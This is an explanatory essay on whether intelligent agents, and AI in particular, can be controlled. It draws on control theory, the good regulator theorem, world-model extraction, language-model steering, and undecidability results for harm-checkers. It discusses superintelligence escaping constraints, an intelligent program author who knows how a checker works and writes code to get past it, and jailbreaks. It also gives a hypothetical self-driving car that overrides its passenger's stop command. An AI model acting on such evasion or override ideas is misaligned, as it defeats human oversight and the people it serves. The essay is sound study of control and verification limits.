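# Can intelligent agents be controlled? Self-modelling, adaptation, novelty and the limits of control

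## What it means to control an agent

Engineering, computer science, philosophy and management theory all study the control of intelligent agents. An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Animals and people are agents, and most accounts also include companies and some computer programs. Much of the vocabulary comes from cybernetics and control theory. Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948, is the study of communication and control in machines and living things. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system by choosing its inputs.

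That vocabulary suits a heating system better than a person. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024), a paper on law and software, distinguishes control systems from agents by the source of their goals. A designer or a process of selection fixes the goals of a control system, while an agent generates goals of its own, with more or less autonomy. Researchers disagree on whether anyone can control an agent that also models itself, learns and produces new behaviour. They also disagree, often without noticing, on what "control" means, and some of the boldest claims are true for only one meaning. A working definition that fits most of the literature is that control is the ability to bring an agent's behaviour, or its results, reliably into a chosen range. A controller is whoever or whatever has that ability.

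### Driving a system into a chosen state

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book on free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett says that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Control is therefore an ability, and a driver who leaves the wheel alone on a straight road is still in control of the car. It also requires wants, so the moon moves the tides without controlling them. The definition covers only B's normal states, so a pilot can control a plane without being able to make it travel underwater.

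Control in this sense is more than causation. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, illustrates the difference by contrasting remote control with ballistic trajectories. Someone who throws a stone causes its whole flight but has no control over it after letting go, whereas the operator of a model aircraft can change its course until it lands. The operator also supplies almost none of the aircraft's power. Donald MacKay made this a criterion in 1964, writing that in a control system the input determines the form of the output without supplying all of its energy (quoted in Winning, *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*).

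In his draft *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988), the computer scientist John McCarthy complained that Dennett had not treated the word "can" carefully enough. McCarthy's own proposal, from work with Patrick Hayes in 1969, concerns networks of simple automata that send one another signals. Automaton 1 can put automaton 3 into state 7 by time 10 if some sequence of signals from automaton 1 would have that effect, even if automaton 1 actually sends a different sequence. To find out what automaton 1 can do, one cuts its output lines, treats them as free inputs to the rest of the network, and works out which states those inputs could put automaton 3 into.

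Control engineers ask nearly the same thing, and they call the answer the reachable set: all the outputs that some input can produce from a given starting state. A system has controllability if every desired output is reachable from every starting state (or, in weaker versions, from a stated share of them). Two variables are enough to show how it can fail. Let *u* be the input that the controller chooses at each step, and let a prime mark the value one step later:

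$$x_1' = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_2 + u$$

$$x_2' = 0.9\,x_2$$

Suppose the system starts at (0, 8) and the goal is to set both variables. After one step the first variable equals 1.6 + *u*, which the controller can set to any number, but the second is 7.2 whatever the input. After two steps the second is 6.48. The reachable set at each step is a single line in the plane of possible states, and no input can produce the state (0, 20). Rudolf Kalman's standard test gives the same result without simulating the system. The input pushes the state in the direction (1, 0), and one step later that push has become (0.5, 0). Both lie along the first axis, but a two-variable system needs two independent directions to be controllable.

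A system is observable if one can work out its internal state from its outputs. Suppose a meter shows only the first variable. If it reads 0 and then 1.6, with no input in between, the second variable must have been 1.6 ÷ 0.2 = 8. So an observer can know the second variable exactly without being able to change it.

Now turn the coupling round, so that the first variable feeds the second:

$$x_1' = 0.5\,x_1 + u$$

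$$x_2' = 0.2\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2$$

From (0, 0), an input of 5 followed by an input of −2.5 brings the system to (0, 1). The controller has moved the second variable, which the input doesn't affect directly. But the meter on the first variable carries no information about the second. If the second variable had started at some unknown value *s*, it would have ended at 1 + 0.81*s*, and the meter reading would have been the same. Being able to steer a system and being able to know its state are separate properties, and a system can have either without the other.

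In the first pair of equations, a controller that cares only about the first variable can make it hit any target at every step by choosing *u* to cancel the other terms. The system as a whole is not controllable, but that makes no difference for this purpose. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* includes the purpose in its concept of control, which has a target, either a point or a whole region of possible behaviour, and a direction, either to reach the target or to avoid it. Keeping an agent out of one bad region usually requires much less control than being able to put it anywhere.

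### Influence, and control without command

Some definitions of control are so broad that intelligent agents would clearly be controllable. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control*, a dictionary entry, lists one from the communication theorist Klaus Krippendorff, in which the sender of any one-way communication exercises control over the receiver because the message conditions what the receiver does. By this definition, a road sign controls drivers.

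*Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers*, a paper on whether groups can have moral duties, draws a more useful distinction between influencing an agent's goals and being decisive over what they are. A decisive party need not interfere, because the agent keeps its goals only if that party allows it to. In terms of reachable sets, control lets the controller choose an outcome, whereas influence only changes the probabilities of different outcomes. An advertiser who raises sales by two per cent has influenced many shoppers but could not say what any of them will buy.

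All these definitions have the form "A controls B". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out B and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Someone who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise, because it will happen anyway. Someone who wins a lottery without cheating was not in control either, because nobody can do that reliably. The reliability required depends on the goal and on who sets it; an engineer may accept equipment that works 95% of the time.

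Chin and colleagues illustrate the benefit of this change with a delivery company that wants parcels to arrive on time. The company sets the routes, imposes constraints and pays a bonus for meeting a delivery target, and the drivers, who have goals of their own, decide the rest. The company often cannot intervene much more directly than this without reducing the drivers' own capacity to set goals. Chin and colleagues list four conditions for being in control: the ability to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough variety of response to deal with what happens in the environment (the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's "requisite variety"), and parts whose goals fit the goals of the whole.

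A company can steer its drivers with bonuses while knowing nothing about their brains. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) offers an explanation: mental states such as intentions make the difference to what a person does, while specific neural states are too fine-grained to do so. For example, if a person intends to raise an arm, it goes up, in this situation and in similar ones, and without that intention it stays down. If this is right, a controller who can change what a driver intends can change what the driver does while knowing almost nothing about the underlying neural states.

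Some social theorists think even this claims too much. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who argue that outsiders can only perturb a social system, never command it, and who recommend "attunement", which means watching how the system operates and shaping its conditions. The reply is that doing this to get a desired result is very close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control. That seems right, so much of the disagreement is about words. But a company that controls deliveries in this sense cannot claim to know what a particular driver will do on a particular afternoon, and with some agents, people worry about exactly such individual actions.

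### Complete control and enough control

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* uses a far stricter standard, defining complete control of an AI as the ability to fully predict its actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider argues that nobody could have this over a superintelligent AI, and recommends that developers aim for methods with a small but non-zero error rate and put their effort into detecting deviations. The conclusion about complete control may well be true, but it would also be true of a rider's control over a horse or a bank's control over its tellers, because a single exception is enough to fail the definition. An impossibility result for complete control therefore doesn't settle how much partial control is possible.

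Control can be treated as a matter of degree. In *The contours of control*, Shepherd measures agents' control over carrying out their own intentions by their success rate across a large and well-selected set of circumstances, including some that never arise. One agent's control over another can be measured in the same way, by the proportion of relevant situations in which the controller gets the other's behaviour into the chosen range. The result depends almost entirely on which situations are included. If a guard dog obeys in 999 out of 1,000 training sessions, its owner still knows little about what it will do when a burglar offers it food.

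Whether a success rate is high enough also depends on how bad the failures are. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that a good success rate is not enough for the most capable systems, because there is no such thing as partial safety when a failure could end humanity. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. His opposite extreme is an unchanging tic-tac-toe program, which people can verify by reading its source code and which he calls fully controllable. Most agents of practical interest lie between the two, and a result about either extreme does not automatically apply to them.

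Yampolskiy also separates four kinds of control by what happens when the passenger in a self-driving car says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway.
- Under implicit control it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road.
- Under aligned control it works out that the passenger is probably looking for a restroom, and pulls over at the first rest stop.
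- Under delegated control it waits for no command at all and stops at a gym, because it believes that the passenger could do with a workout.

(Haider uses two of the same words differently: "explicit" for hard-coded rules, "implicit" for shaping an AI's behaviour through its training environment and rewards.)

Going down the list, the passenger has to specify less and the car has to rely more on its model of the passenger. The explicit car is the easiest to predict, but it may get everyone killed. The aligned car will usually do what the passenger hoped for, but its behaviour depends on a guess about what she wants. If she asks to stop because she smells smoke, the car may guess wrong and drive on to the next rest stop.

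Yampolskiy says the AI is in control in the delegated case. He is right by Dennett's definition, because the passenger cannot put the car into the state she wants. The answer is less clear under the definition that Chin and colleagues use. If her considered goal is better health and she can still cancel the arrangement, the car may be part of how she achieves that goal. If she cannot cancel it, she has lost the ability to revise her goals, which is one of their four conditions, so she is not in control under either definition.

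### Intelligence and three capacities

Yampolskiy takes his definition of intelligence from the computer scientist Shane Legg and colleagues, who condensed a large number of definitions into one. It is usually worded as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Even a very strong chess engine scores poorly by this definition because it operates in only one environment.

The definition does not specify how an agent achieves control. Three capacities matter for this. The first is a self-model, an agent's internal representation of itself, its situation and its likely behaviour. McCarthy's example of a robot that has to paint both a ceiling and a stepladder illustrates a simple self-model. The robot needs to represent that it can do the jobs in either order, so that it can choose to paint the ceiling first and avoid getting paint on its feet. A robot that reasoned "I am deterministic,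 so I will do whichever I am fated to do" would have a more accurate self-model in one respect, but it would not do any painting.

Adaptation is a lasting change in how an agent responds, caused by experience or selection. A thermostat responds to cold, but it will respond the same way next year, so it does not adapt. Winning draws a similar contrast between an electric fan, which people build and repair, and an organism, which must keep rebuilding its own structures and modifies them as circumstances change.

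Generativity is the capacity to produce outputs that are new to the observer and that nobody listed in advance. A mathematician's results can't be written out beforehand the way every position in tic-tac-toe can. Chin and colleagues remark that a mathematician may even set out to prove a theorem without knowing which theorem it will be. Because novelty is relative to the observer, a fully deterministic program can be generative. People often pay for this novelty. In Winning's terms, a controller is closed-ended if it has a fixed relation between input and output, and open-ended if others can rely on it to choose an appropriate response. Patients want their doctor to be open-ended, and they accept that this can mean treatments nobody wrote down beforehand.

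A system can have some of these capacities without the others. A spam filter adapts but has no self-model, and a program that strings random words together is generative but learns nothing. Still, each capacity helps an agent cope with unfamiliar environments, so it is reasonable to expect more of all three in more intelligent agents. The argument below depends on a fairly tight connection between intelligence and these capacities, which this expectation does not establish.

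### The argument

Parts of the argument appear in many sources. Yampolskiy quotes many people who doubt that control is possible. One reasons that humans could not control superintelligences because they would not understand them. Another says that a superhuman intelligence can, by definition, escape any artificial constraint. A third argues that because computers can adapt through machine learning, we should distrust assumptions about what a superintelligent AI will eventually do. Haider adds a 2015 remark by Klein about novelty, that whoever builds a system that can behave in truly unexpected ways cannot, by definition, verify that it is safe.

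How much the argument has to prove varies with the meaning of control. Under Haider's definition the step from control to understanding is free, because full prediction is already part of what "complete control" means. For the delivery company, someone would have to show that the parcels cannot arrive on time unless head office understands its drivers, and how well. Put together, and stated about control in general, the argument runs:

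1. Control requires understanding. A controller has to know an agent well enough to predict what it will do.
2. Control requires constraint. A controller has to reduce the set of things that the agent can do or bring about.
3. Self-modelling, adaptation and generativity defeat both requirements. An agent with these capacities outgrows any description of it and finds ways around any constraint.
4. Intelligence brings these capacities with it. Therefore intelligence limits control, and the more intelligent an agent is, the less anyone can control it.

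## Does control require understanding?

A famous theorem seems to support the first premise. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) set out to prove the claim in their title. A regulator is a controller meant to hold a result steady. Until then, people had treated modelling as one of several ways to design a regulator. If Conant and Ashby were right, modelling is necessary, and nobody can control an agent that nobody can model.

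### The good regulator theorem

In their setup, disturbances act on a system, a regulator responds, and the system's state and the response together determine an outcome. Their example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances include the bird's angle of flight, the wind and the light. The system is the bird and the gun, the regulator is whatever goes on in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is good if the shot hits the bird.

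Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which expresses how scattered they are:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\,\log p(z_k)$$

Here *p*(*z*<sub>k</sub>) is the probability of outcome *z*<sub>k</sub>. If the same outcome always occurs, the entropy is zero, and a regulator is optimal if no other regulator would make the entropy lower. (This isn't quite what a hunter wants. One who misses every time also achieves an entropy of zero.)

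The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that in some state of the system an optimal regulator sometimes chooses a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. For instance, suppose the state comes up half the time, the regulator tosses a coin to choose between the two responses, and every other state leads to A. Then A has a probability of 0.75 and B of 0.25, and the entropy of the outcomes is about 0.81 bits. The regulator could reduce the entropy to zero by always choosing the response that leads to A, so it wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome in each state. If several responses lead to that outcome, choosing among them at random gains nothing, and the simplest optimal regulator always uses the same one. Its behaviour is then a function from states of the system to responses, which is all that "model" means in the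 theorem.

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem requires very little of a model. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the regulator in the proof sees the system's state perfectly, so a device that only copies its input to its output would count as a model. A constant function also counts, so by this definition a watchman who locks every door at ten o'clock, whatever happens, has a model of the burglars. Conant and Ashby also concede that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, although they consider those regulators needlessly complex.

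Wentworth then works out when a regulator must hold a model. In his version, the regulator receives information in two rounds. It stores as little as it can from the first, and the second determines which of many possible problems it must solve. Since it can't know the problem in advance, it has to keep everything that could matter to any of them. Wentworth proves that what it keeps must be equivalent to the probabilities of all the system's possible states, given the evidence so far. A nurse writing handover notes is in roughly this position. She doesn't know what will go wrong overnight, so she has to describe the patient rather than just list instructions. But the proof assumes optimal decisions and a rich enough set of possible problems. A controller that faces one kind of problem, or that only has to do well enough, may need to store much less.

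Control engineers have a narrower result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Suppose a controller must bring an error to zero and keep it there despite every disturbance of a certain kind, even if the machine's parameters differ slightly from what the designer assumed. The controller must then contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

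Cruise control in a car shows why. If the controller opens the throttle in proportion to the shortfall in speed, it needs some shortfall to keep the throttle open, so on a long hill the car settles slightly below the set speed. If the controller also adds up all past shortfalls and opens the throttle further as the total grows, the car can only settle at exactly the set speed, because any remaining shortfall would keep the total growing. The total stays constant when the shortfall is zero, which makes it a simple model of a steady slope, which is also constant. To cancel a regular swell, a ship's autopilot would need something that oscillates at the frequency of the waves. In both cases the required model is of the disturbance, and the cruise controller contains no description of the engine.

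### Models that an observer supplies

Artificial life researchers, who build simple creatures in software or hardware, have produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) redefines what it means to have a model so that Conant and Ashby's slogan still holds for such agents.

For example, suppose a thermostat turns a heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and the room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. Starting from 19 degrees with the heater on, the thermostat and the room pass through four joint states, (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21) and (off, 20), before repeating. Virgo and colleagues call such a collection a regulating set because every state in it is acceptable and the system never leaves it.

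An observer can read beliefs off this set. Whenever the heater is on, the temperature is 19 or 20, so the observer may interpret "on" as the belief that it is 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is 20 or 21. These beliefs also change in a sensible way. Someone who believed that the room was at 19 or 20 degrees with the heater on would expect 20 or 21 a minute later, and a reading of 21 would settle the matter. At that reading the thermostat switches off, and 21 is one of the temperatures that "off" stands for. (The new belief is vaguer than the evidence allows. Virgo and colleagues let agents forget things, provided that they don't come to believe anything false.)

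Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent can keep itself and its environment in acceptable states, from some suitable start, if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about the environment that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The proof covers deterministic systems that move in discrete steps, and it needs far fewer assumptions than the original theorem. But the model now depends partly on the observer, who chooses where the agent ends and what it is trying to do, and another observer might choose differently.

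The model may also be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open without sensing anything or changing its state, yet under the theorem an observer can attribute to it a belief about the door. That belief never changes, so there is little point in taking it seriously. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, who has to update their beliefs with every clue to solve the case. Most organisms are somewhere in between. Wentworth remarked in episode 15 of the AXRP podcast (2022) that biologists always describe the bacterium *E. coli* as collecting information, keeping an internal model and making decisions, but the models they write down for it are simple dynamical systems. If Virgo and colleagues are right, the two descriptions need not conflict.

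This gives the first premise little support. An observer can describe every successful controller as having a model, but that description follows from the controller's success, so nobody could use the theorem to show that a would-be controller will fail because it does not understand its target. Conant and Ashby concluded from their result that designers should always begin by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues reject this advice.

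### World models in general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts goals with several steps, such as repairing a machine by a fixed series of actions or else finding an engineer, and that achieves them nearly as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that one can work out from the agent's choices the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. They call this table of probabilities a world model.

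The extraction uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two ways. Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes, and an experimenter wants to extract that figure from the robot. To meet the goal she gives it, the robot can either ring a bell and then push the door ten times with at most *k* openings, or flash a light and then push ten times with more than *k* openings. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it should pick the likelier alternative, and its first action shows which one that is. For *k* = 6, more than six openings has a probability of 0.65, so a perfect robot flashes the light. For *k* = 7, at most seven openings has a probability of 0.62, so it rings the bell. Because the robot's choice switches at seven out of ten, the experimenter estimates the door's chance of opening as 0.7.

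A less than perfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but not by much if it can handle long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate differs from the true probability *P* by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With a failure rate of 10%, the bound for the door is about 0.07 at 101 steps and about 0.007 at 10,001 steps. Agents that care only about the very next step are exempt. Richens and colleagues construct one that acts optimally whatever the probabilities are, so its choices reveal nothing about them.

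They also tried a simplified version of the method on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. The agent must then do more than half as well as the best possible agent, because otherwise it could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough for deterministic agents that see the whole state. In each question, the agent chooses between one run of identical results and another, and the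 error shrinks faster, in proportion to log *n*/*n*.

Cifuentes explains that the extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. The goals refer to true states of the world and have no deadline, so an agent that sees nothing can meet its goal by wandering at random, without ever finding out that it has. Its only informed choice is the first one. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false, which matters because most people who want to control something have a deadline.

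These theorems apply to control if we treat the controller as the general agent and a horse as part of its environment. A rider who can get the horse to do many different things, over many steps, must have knowledge from which one could work out how the horse tends to respond to each of her actions. So the premise that control requires understanding holds for versatile, far-sighted controllers, within the assumptions of the proofs. But this understanding covers only how the horse tends to respond, not why it responds that way.

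The table can also have serious gaps. For very unlikely events, the error that the theorem allows may be many times larger than the probability, so a highly competent controller may know almost nothing about them. The guard dog's owner is in this position, because none of the thousand training sessions included a burglar with a sausage. The proofs also assume that the probabilities stay the same over time, which may not hold for an agent that learns.

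Richens and colleagues think their result could help with safety, because people could extract a world model from a capable AI system and use it to check the system's plans. The more capable the system, the more accurate the model would be. If this worked, people could understand more about a system as it became more intelligent, whereas the argument against control predicts they would understand less. But the method recovers the agent's knowledge of the world, not its goals. It also works only if the agent pursues whatever goal the experimenter gives it, which means the experimenter must already have a good deal of control.

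### Getting by with very little

People rode horses for more than three thousand years before anyone identified a nerve cell. A trainer can teach a dog to sit reliably by rewarding it each time it sits, without any theory of how reward changes the brain. Michael Levin uses the term "persuadability" for how open a system is to this sort of steering, by signals, training or reasons instead of rewiring. Riders and trainers show that control doesn't require knowledge of mechanism. It may still require prediction, because a good rider can predict quite well what the horse will do when she shifts her weight.

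Feedback controllers need even less. A thermostat measures the error, the gap between the actual and target temperatures, and acts to reduce it without forecasting the weather or the heat loss through the windows. The standard industrial version is the PID controller, which responds to the present error, the sum of past errors and the rate at which the error is changing. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) discusses it as a case of good regulation. The designer must at least know whether an action will raise or lower the quantity being controlled, since a thermostat that turned the heating on in hot rooms would increase the error.

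The designer must also know something about delays. Suppose a controller subtracts the whole measured error at each step. If the measurement is current, an error of 1 disappears in one step. If the measurement is one step old, the error runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats. If it is two steps old, the swings grow: 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4. With a delay of one step, subtracting only a quarter of the measured error would settle the system, although more slowly. But the designer has to know roughly how long the delay is to choose that fraction.

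Conant and Ashby called controllers of this kind "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because they can respond only after an error has occurred. In their example, a cow enters a stream of ice-cold air, and nerves in its skin detect the cold before its blood cools. The cow produces more heat, and its blood temperature rises without first falling. If the cow relied only on blood temperature, its blood would have to cool before it responded. Information about causes therefore allows better control than information about errors, and in principle it allows perfect control. This improvement may be unnecessary when an error does little harm, as with a slightly chilled cow, but it matters when an error can't be corrected, as when the hunter has already fired.

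### Prompts against internal steering

Language models allow an unusually direct comparison between control with and without knowledge of mechanism, because researchers can change their internal activity. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of making two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model (with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters) bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. The simplest was to ask for it in the prompt. Another was finetuning, or further training on examples. The remaining methods changed the model's internal activity while it wrote. Some of these used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break the activity down into thousands of features, ideally with one concept to each. A researcher steers with a feature by holding it at a high value.

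The benchmark used 500 concepts for each task. A second language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, addressed the instruction and was fluent. Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero, even if an answer kept mentioning the bridge but ignored the question.

Prompting steered the model best, finetuning came second, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. A new internal steering method, which Wu and colleagues trained on labelled examples, came close to the leaders. A separate test measured how well each method could detect a concept in the model's activity. A very simple internal method, which takes the difference between average activity with and without the concept, did best. The best method for detecting a concept was therefore not the best for steering, which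 is another case where observability and controllability differ.

Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the sparse autoencoders had done badly because researchers had picked the wrong features. They matched features to concepts using Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged by topic, kept the features that seemed likely to affect the output, and set a separate steering strength for each. Steering then came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes less compute than full finetuning, but prompting remained ahead.

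Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. It is unfair as a contest between techniques, but it is quite informative about control, because a rider has the same advantage on a horse that someone else has trained. Developers didn't need to understand the model's internal mechanisms to create that advantage either. They trained the model by repeatedly measuring its errors and adjusting it to reduce them, which is feedback control on a very large scale.

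Still, getting a small, cooperative model to mention a bridge is an easy control problem. Anyone can see from the text whether it worked, and a failure does no harm. Wu and colleagues note that users can bypass both prompting and finetuning with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its instructions. They also note that neither method explains why a model behaves as it does.

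### Prediction and mechanism

For most purposes, then, a controller needs to know how its actions affect the result it cares about, as precisely as its goal requires. The delivery company, for instance, has to know how bonuses affect punctuality, but not which street a driver will take. The first premise requires the controller to know what the agent will do. Some goals don't need that much knowledge, and for others it isn't enough, because a controller could predict an agent perfectly and still have no way to change its behaviour.

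Knowledge of mechanism becomes valuable when circumstances change. Building on earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt, Richens and colleagues distinguish between changes in an agent's goals and changes in its environment. An agent can pursue new goals in a familiar environment using probabilities alone, but it has to know what causes what to cope with a sufficiently wide range of changes to the environment itself. Suppose a horse is stiff in the back on the days when it shies at gates. A rider can use the stiffness to predict the shying without knowing which causes which. Then a vet treats the back. If pain made the horse shy, it will stop, but if fear of gates made it tense up, it won't. Even a long record of stiff days and bad days won't help the rider predict which will happen.

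A rider can find out whether her horse will shy at a gate by riding at it, because a horse that shies once does little harm. Feedback like this usually makes up for not knowing how an agent works, as long as failures appear early and people can correct them. In Yampolskiy's worst case, people might not be able to recover from a superintelligence's first failure. A controller would then have to predict the agent's behaviour without trial and error, either from knowledge of how the agent works or from a proof about what it will do, if the question is decidable.

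## What cannot be proved in advance about a program

A question is undecidable if no algorithm (a step-by-step procedure a computer could follow) can answer it correctly in every case. Alan Turing found the most famous example in 1936, the halting problem, which is to work out from a program's text and its input whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Running the program is not a solution, because a program that is still going after a year may stop the next day.

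No algorithm solves the problem. Suppose someone claims to have one, called Predictor. A programmer can then write a program called Contrary, which runs Predictor on Contrary's own text. This is possible because a program can reconstruct its own text. If Predictor's answer is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops. Predictor is wrong either way, and the same construction works against any other candidate.

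*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) shows, without relying on a program that refers to itself, that no algorithm can solve the halting problem. It starts from the known fact that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in whole numbers. A program that tries one set of whole numbers after another until it finds a solution will stop only if there is one. An algorithm that solved the halting problem could therefore tell whether any such equation has a solution, which is impossible.

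Henry Rice generalised Turing's result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever prints the letter X, though one can easily check whether a program's text is longer than 100 lines by counting them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out that the theorem covers safety, because safety depends on what a system does and not on how its code is written.

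### The perfect harm-checker

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply these ideas to the control of AI. They imagine a harm-checker that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program on that input would harm people. A controller would use it before every run and block only the harmful runs.

To show that such a checker can't exist, they construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and an input for it, and runs T in isolation so that T can't affect the outside world. If T stops, HaltHarm then does something that harms people. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T stops, so a perfect harm-checker could determine whether T stops by checking whether HaltHarm is harmful when given T and its input. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no perfect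 harm-checker exists.

The proof doesn't require any of these programs to be intelligent. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a simple program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The conjecture holds for even numbers up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but nobody has proved it in general, so nobody knows whether the program will ever open the safe.

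Alfonseca and colleagues bring in superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But what a machine could compute doesn't determine what it will do. A laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, yet it is very predictable when it is running a clock.

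The proof shows that no checker is right about every program. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests that teachers use Rice's theorem to examine claims about content moderation and "aligned" AI, because guarantees that cover arbitrary programs can never be total. This is a sensible use of the theorem, but the theorem does not rule out verifying a given agent. For any one program and input, a correct answer exists, and people may be able to prove it with an argument that works only for that program.

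Research on busy beavers shows that particular cases of an undecidable problem can still be settled. Among very simple machines with a given number of internal states, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can identify all busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, experts believed that about 40 five-state machines would never stop but had not proved it. By 2024 an online collaboration had settled every remaining five-state case. The general problem remains undecidable, and larger machines will need new arguments.

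The theorem rules out a controller that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. It does not rule out a controller that blocks every program, which would prevent all the harm, although nobody would want to use it. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, went much further than the theorem by saying that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible".

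### Finite machines

Turing's proof allows programs unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2<sup>m</sup> possible states. If it runs without further input for 2<sup>m</sup> steps, it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. So if it hasn't done anything forbidden by that point, it never will. Every question about its behaviour is therefore decidable, at least in principle.

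For a machine with 10 bits, the check takes 1,024 steps. For one with 100 bits, it would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second, and an ordinary phone has tens of billions of bits. A cleverer checker could often avoid running the program for that long, but Pérez-Acle proves that it couldn't always. The proof uses a variant of Contrary that runs the checker on its own code and, if the checker answers within a time limit, does the opposite of what it predicted. A checker that is always right must therefore spend roughly the whole time limit on some programs. In a simulation, eight checkers were each tested on a program written to defeat them. The seven faster checkers were wrong at every time limit, and only the one that ran the program for the full time was right.

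Programs of this sort are rare unless somebody sets out to write them. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, and only 1.6% of those whose behaviour he could determine were unsafe. Running the longest programs for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but running programs for 128 steps missed none at any length. This is encouraging for checking code that wasn't written to deceive the checker, but less so if the author is an intelligent agent that knows how the checker works and wants to get past it. The theorem applies regardless of intelligence, but an intelligent author could make the difficult cases much more common.

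### What a cautious checker costs

A checker can be useful without being right about every program. It can accept only programs it can show to be harmless and reject the rest, including some harmless ones. Suppose no program may unlock a house's electronic lock unless someone has entered the owner's code. Checker A accepts a program only if it contains no unlock command. Checker B also accepts a program if every unlock command comes immediately after a successful check of the code.

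| Program | Obeys the rule? | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the lights at dusk | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| Ask for the code; if it is right, unlock | Yes | Rejects | Accepts |
| Ask for the code; store whether it was right; turn on the hall light; unlock if the stored answer is yes | Yes | Rejects | Rejects |
| Go through the even numbers; unlock on finding one that is not the sum of two primes | Unknown | Rejects | Rejects |
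| Unlock at noon | No | Rejects | Rejects |

Neither checker ever accepts a program that breaks the rule. Checker A accepts one of the three programs known to be harmless, and with it in charge the owner can't get into the house. Checker B accepts two of them. It rejects the third only because it doesn't keep track of stored answers. The programmer can get round this by turning on the hall light before asking for the code, so in this case the checker's caution takes up a few minutes of the programmer's time.

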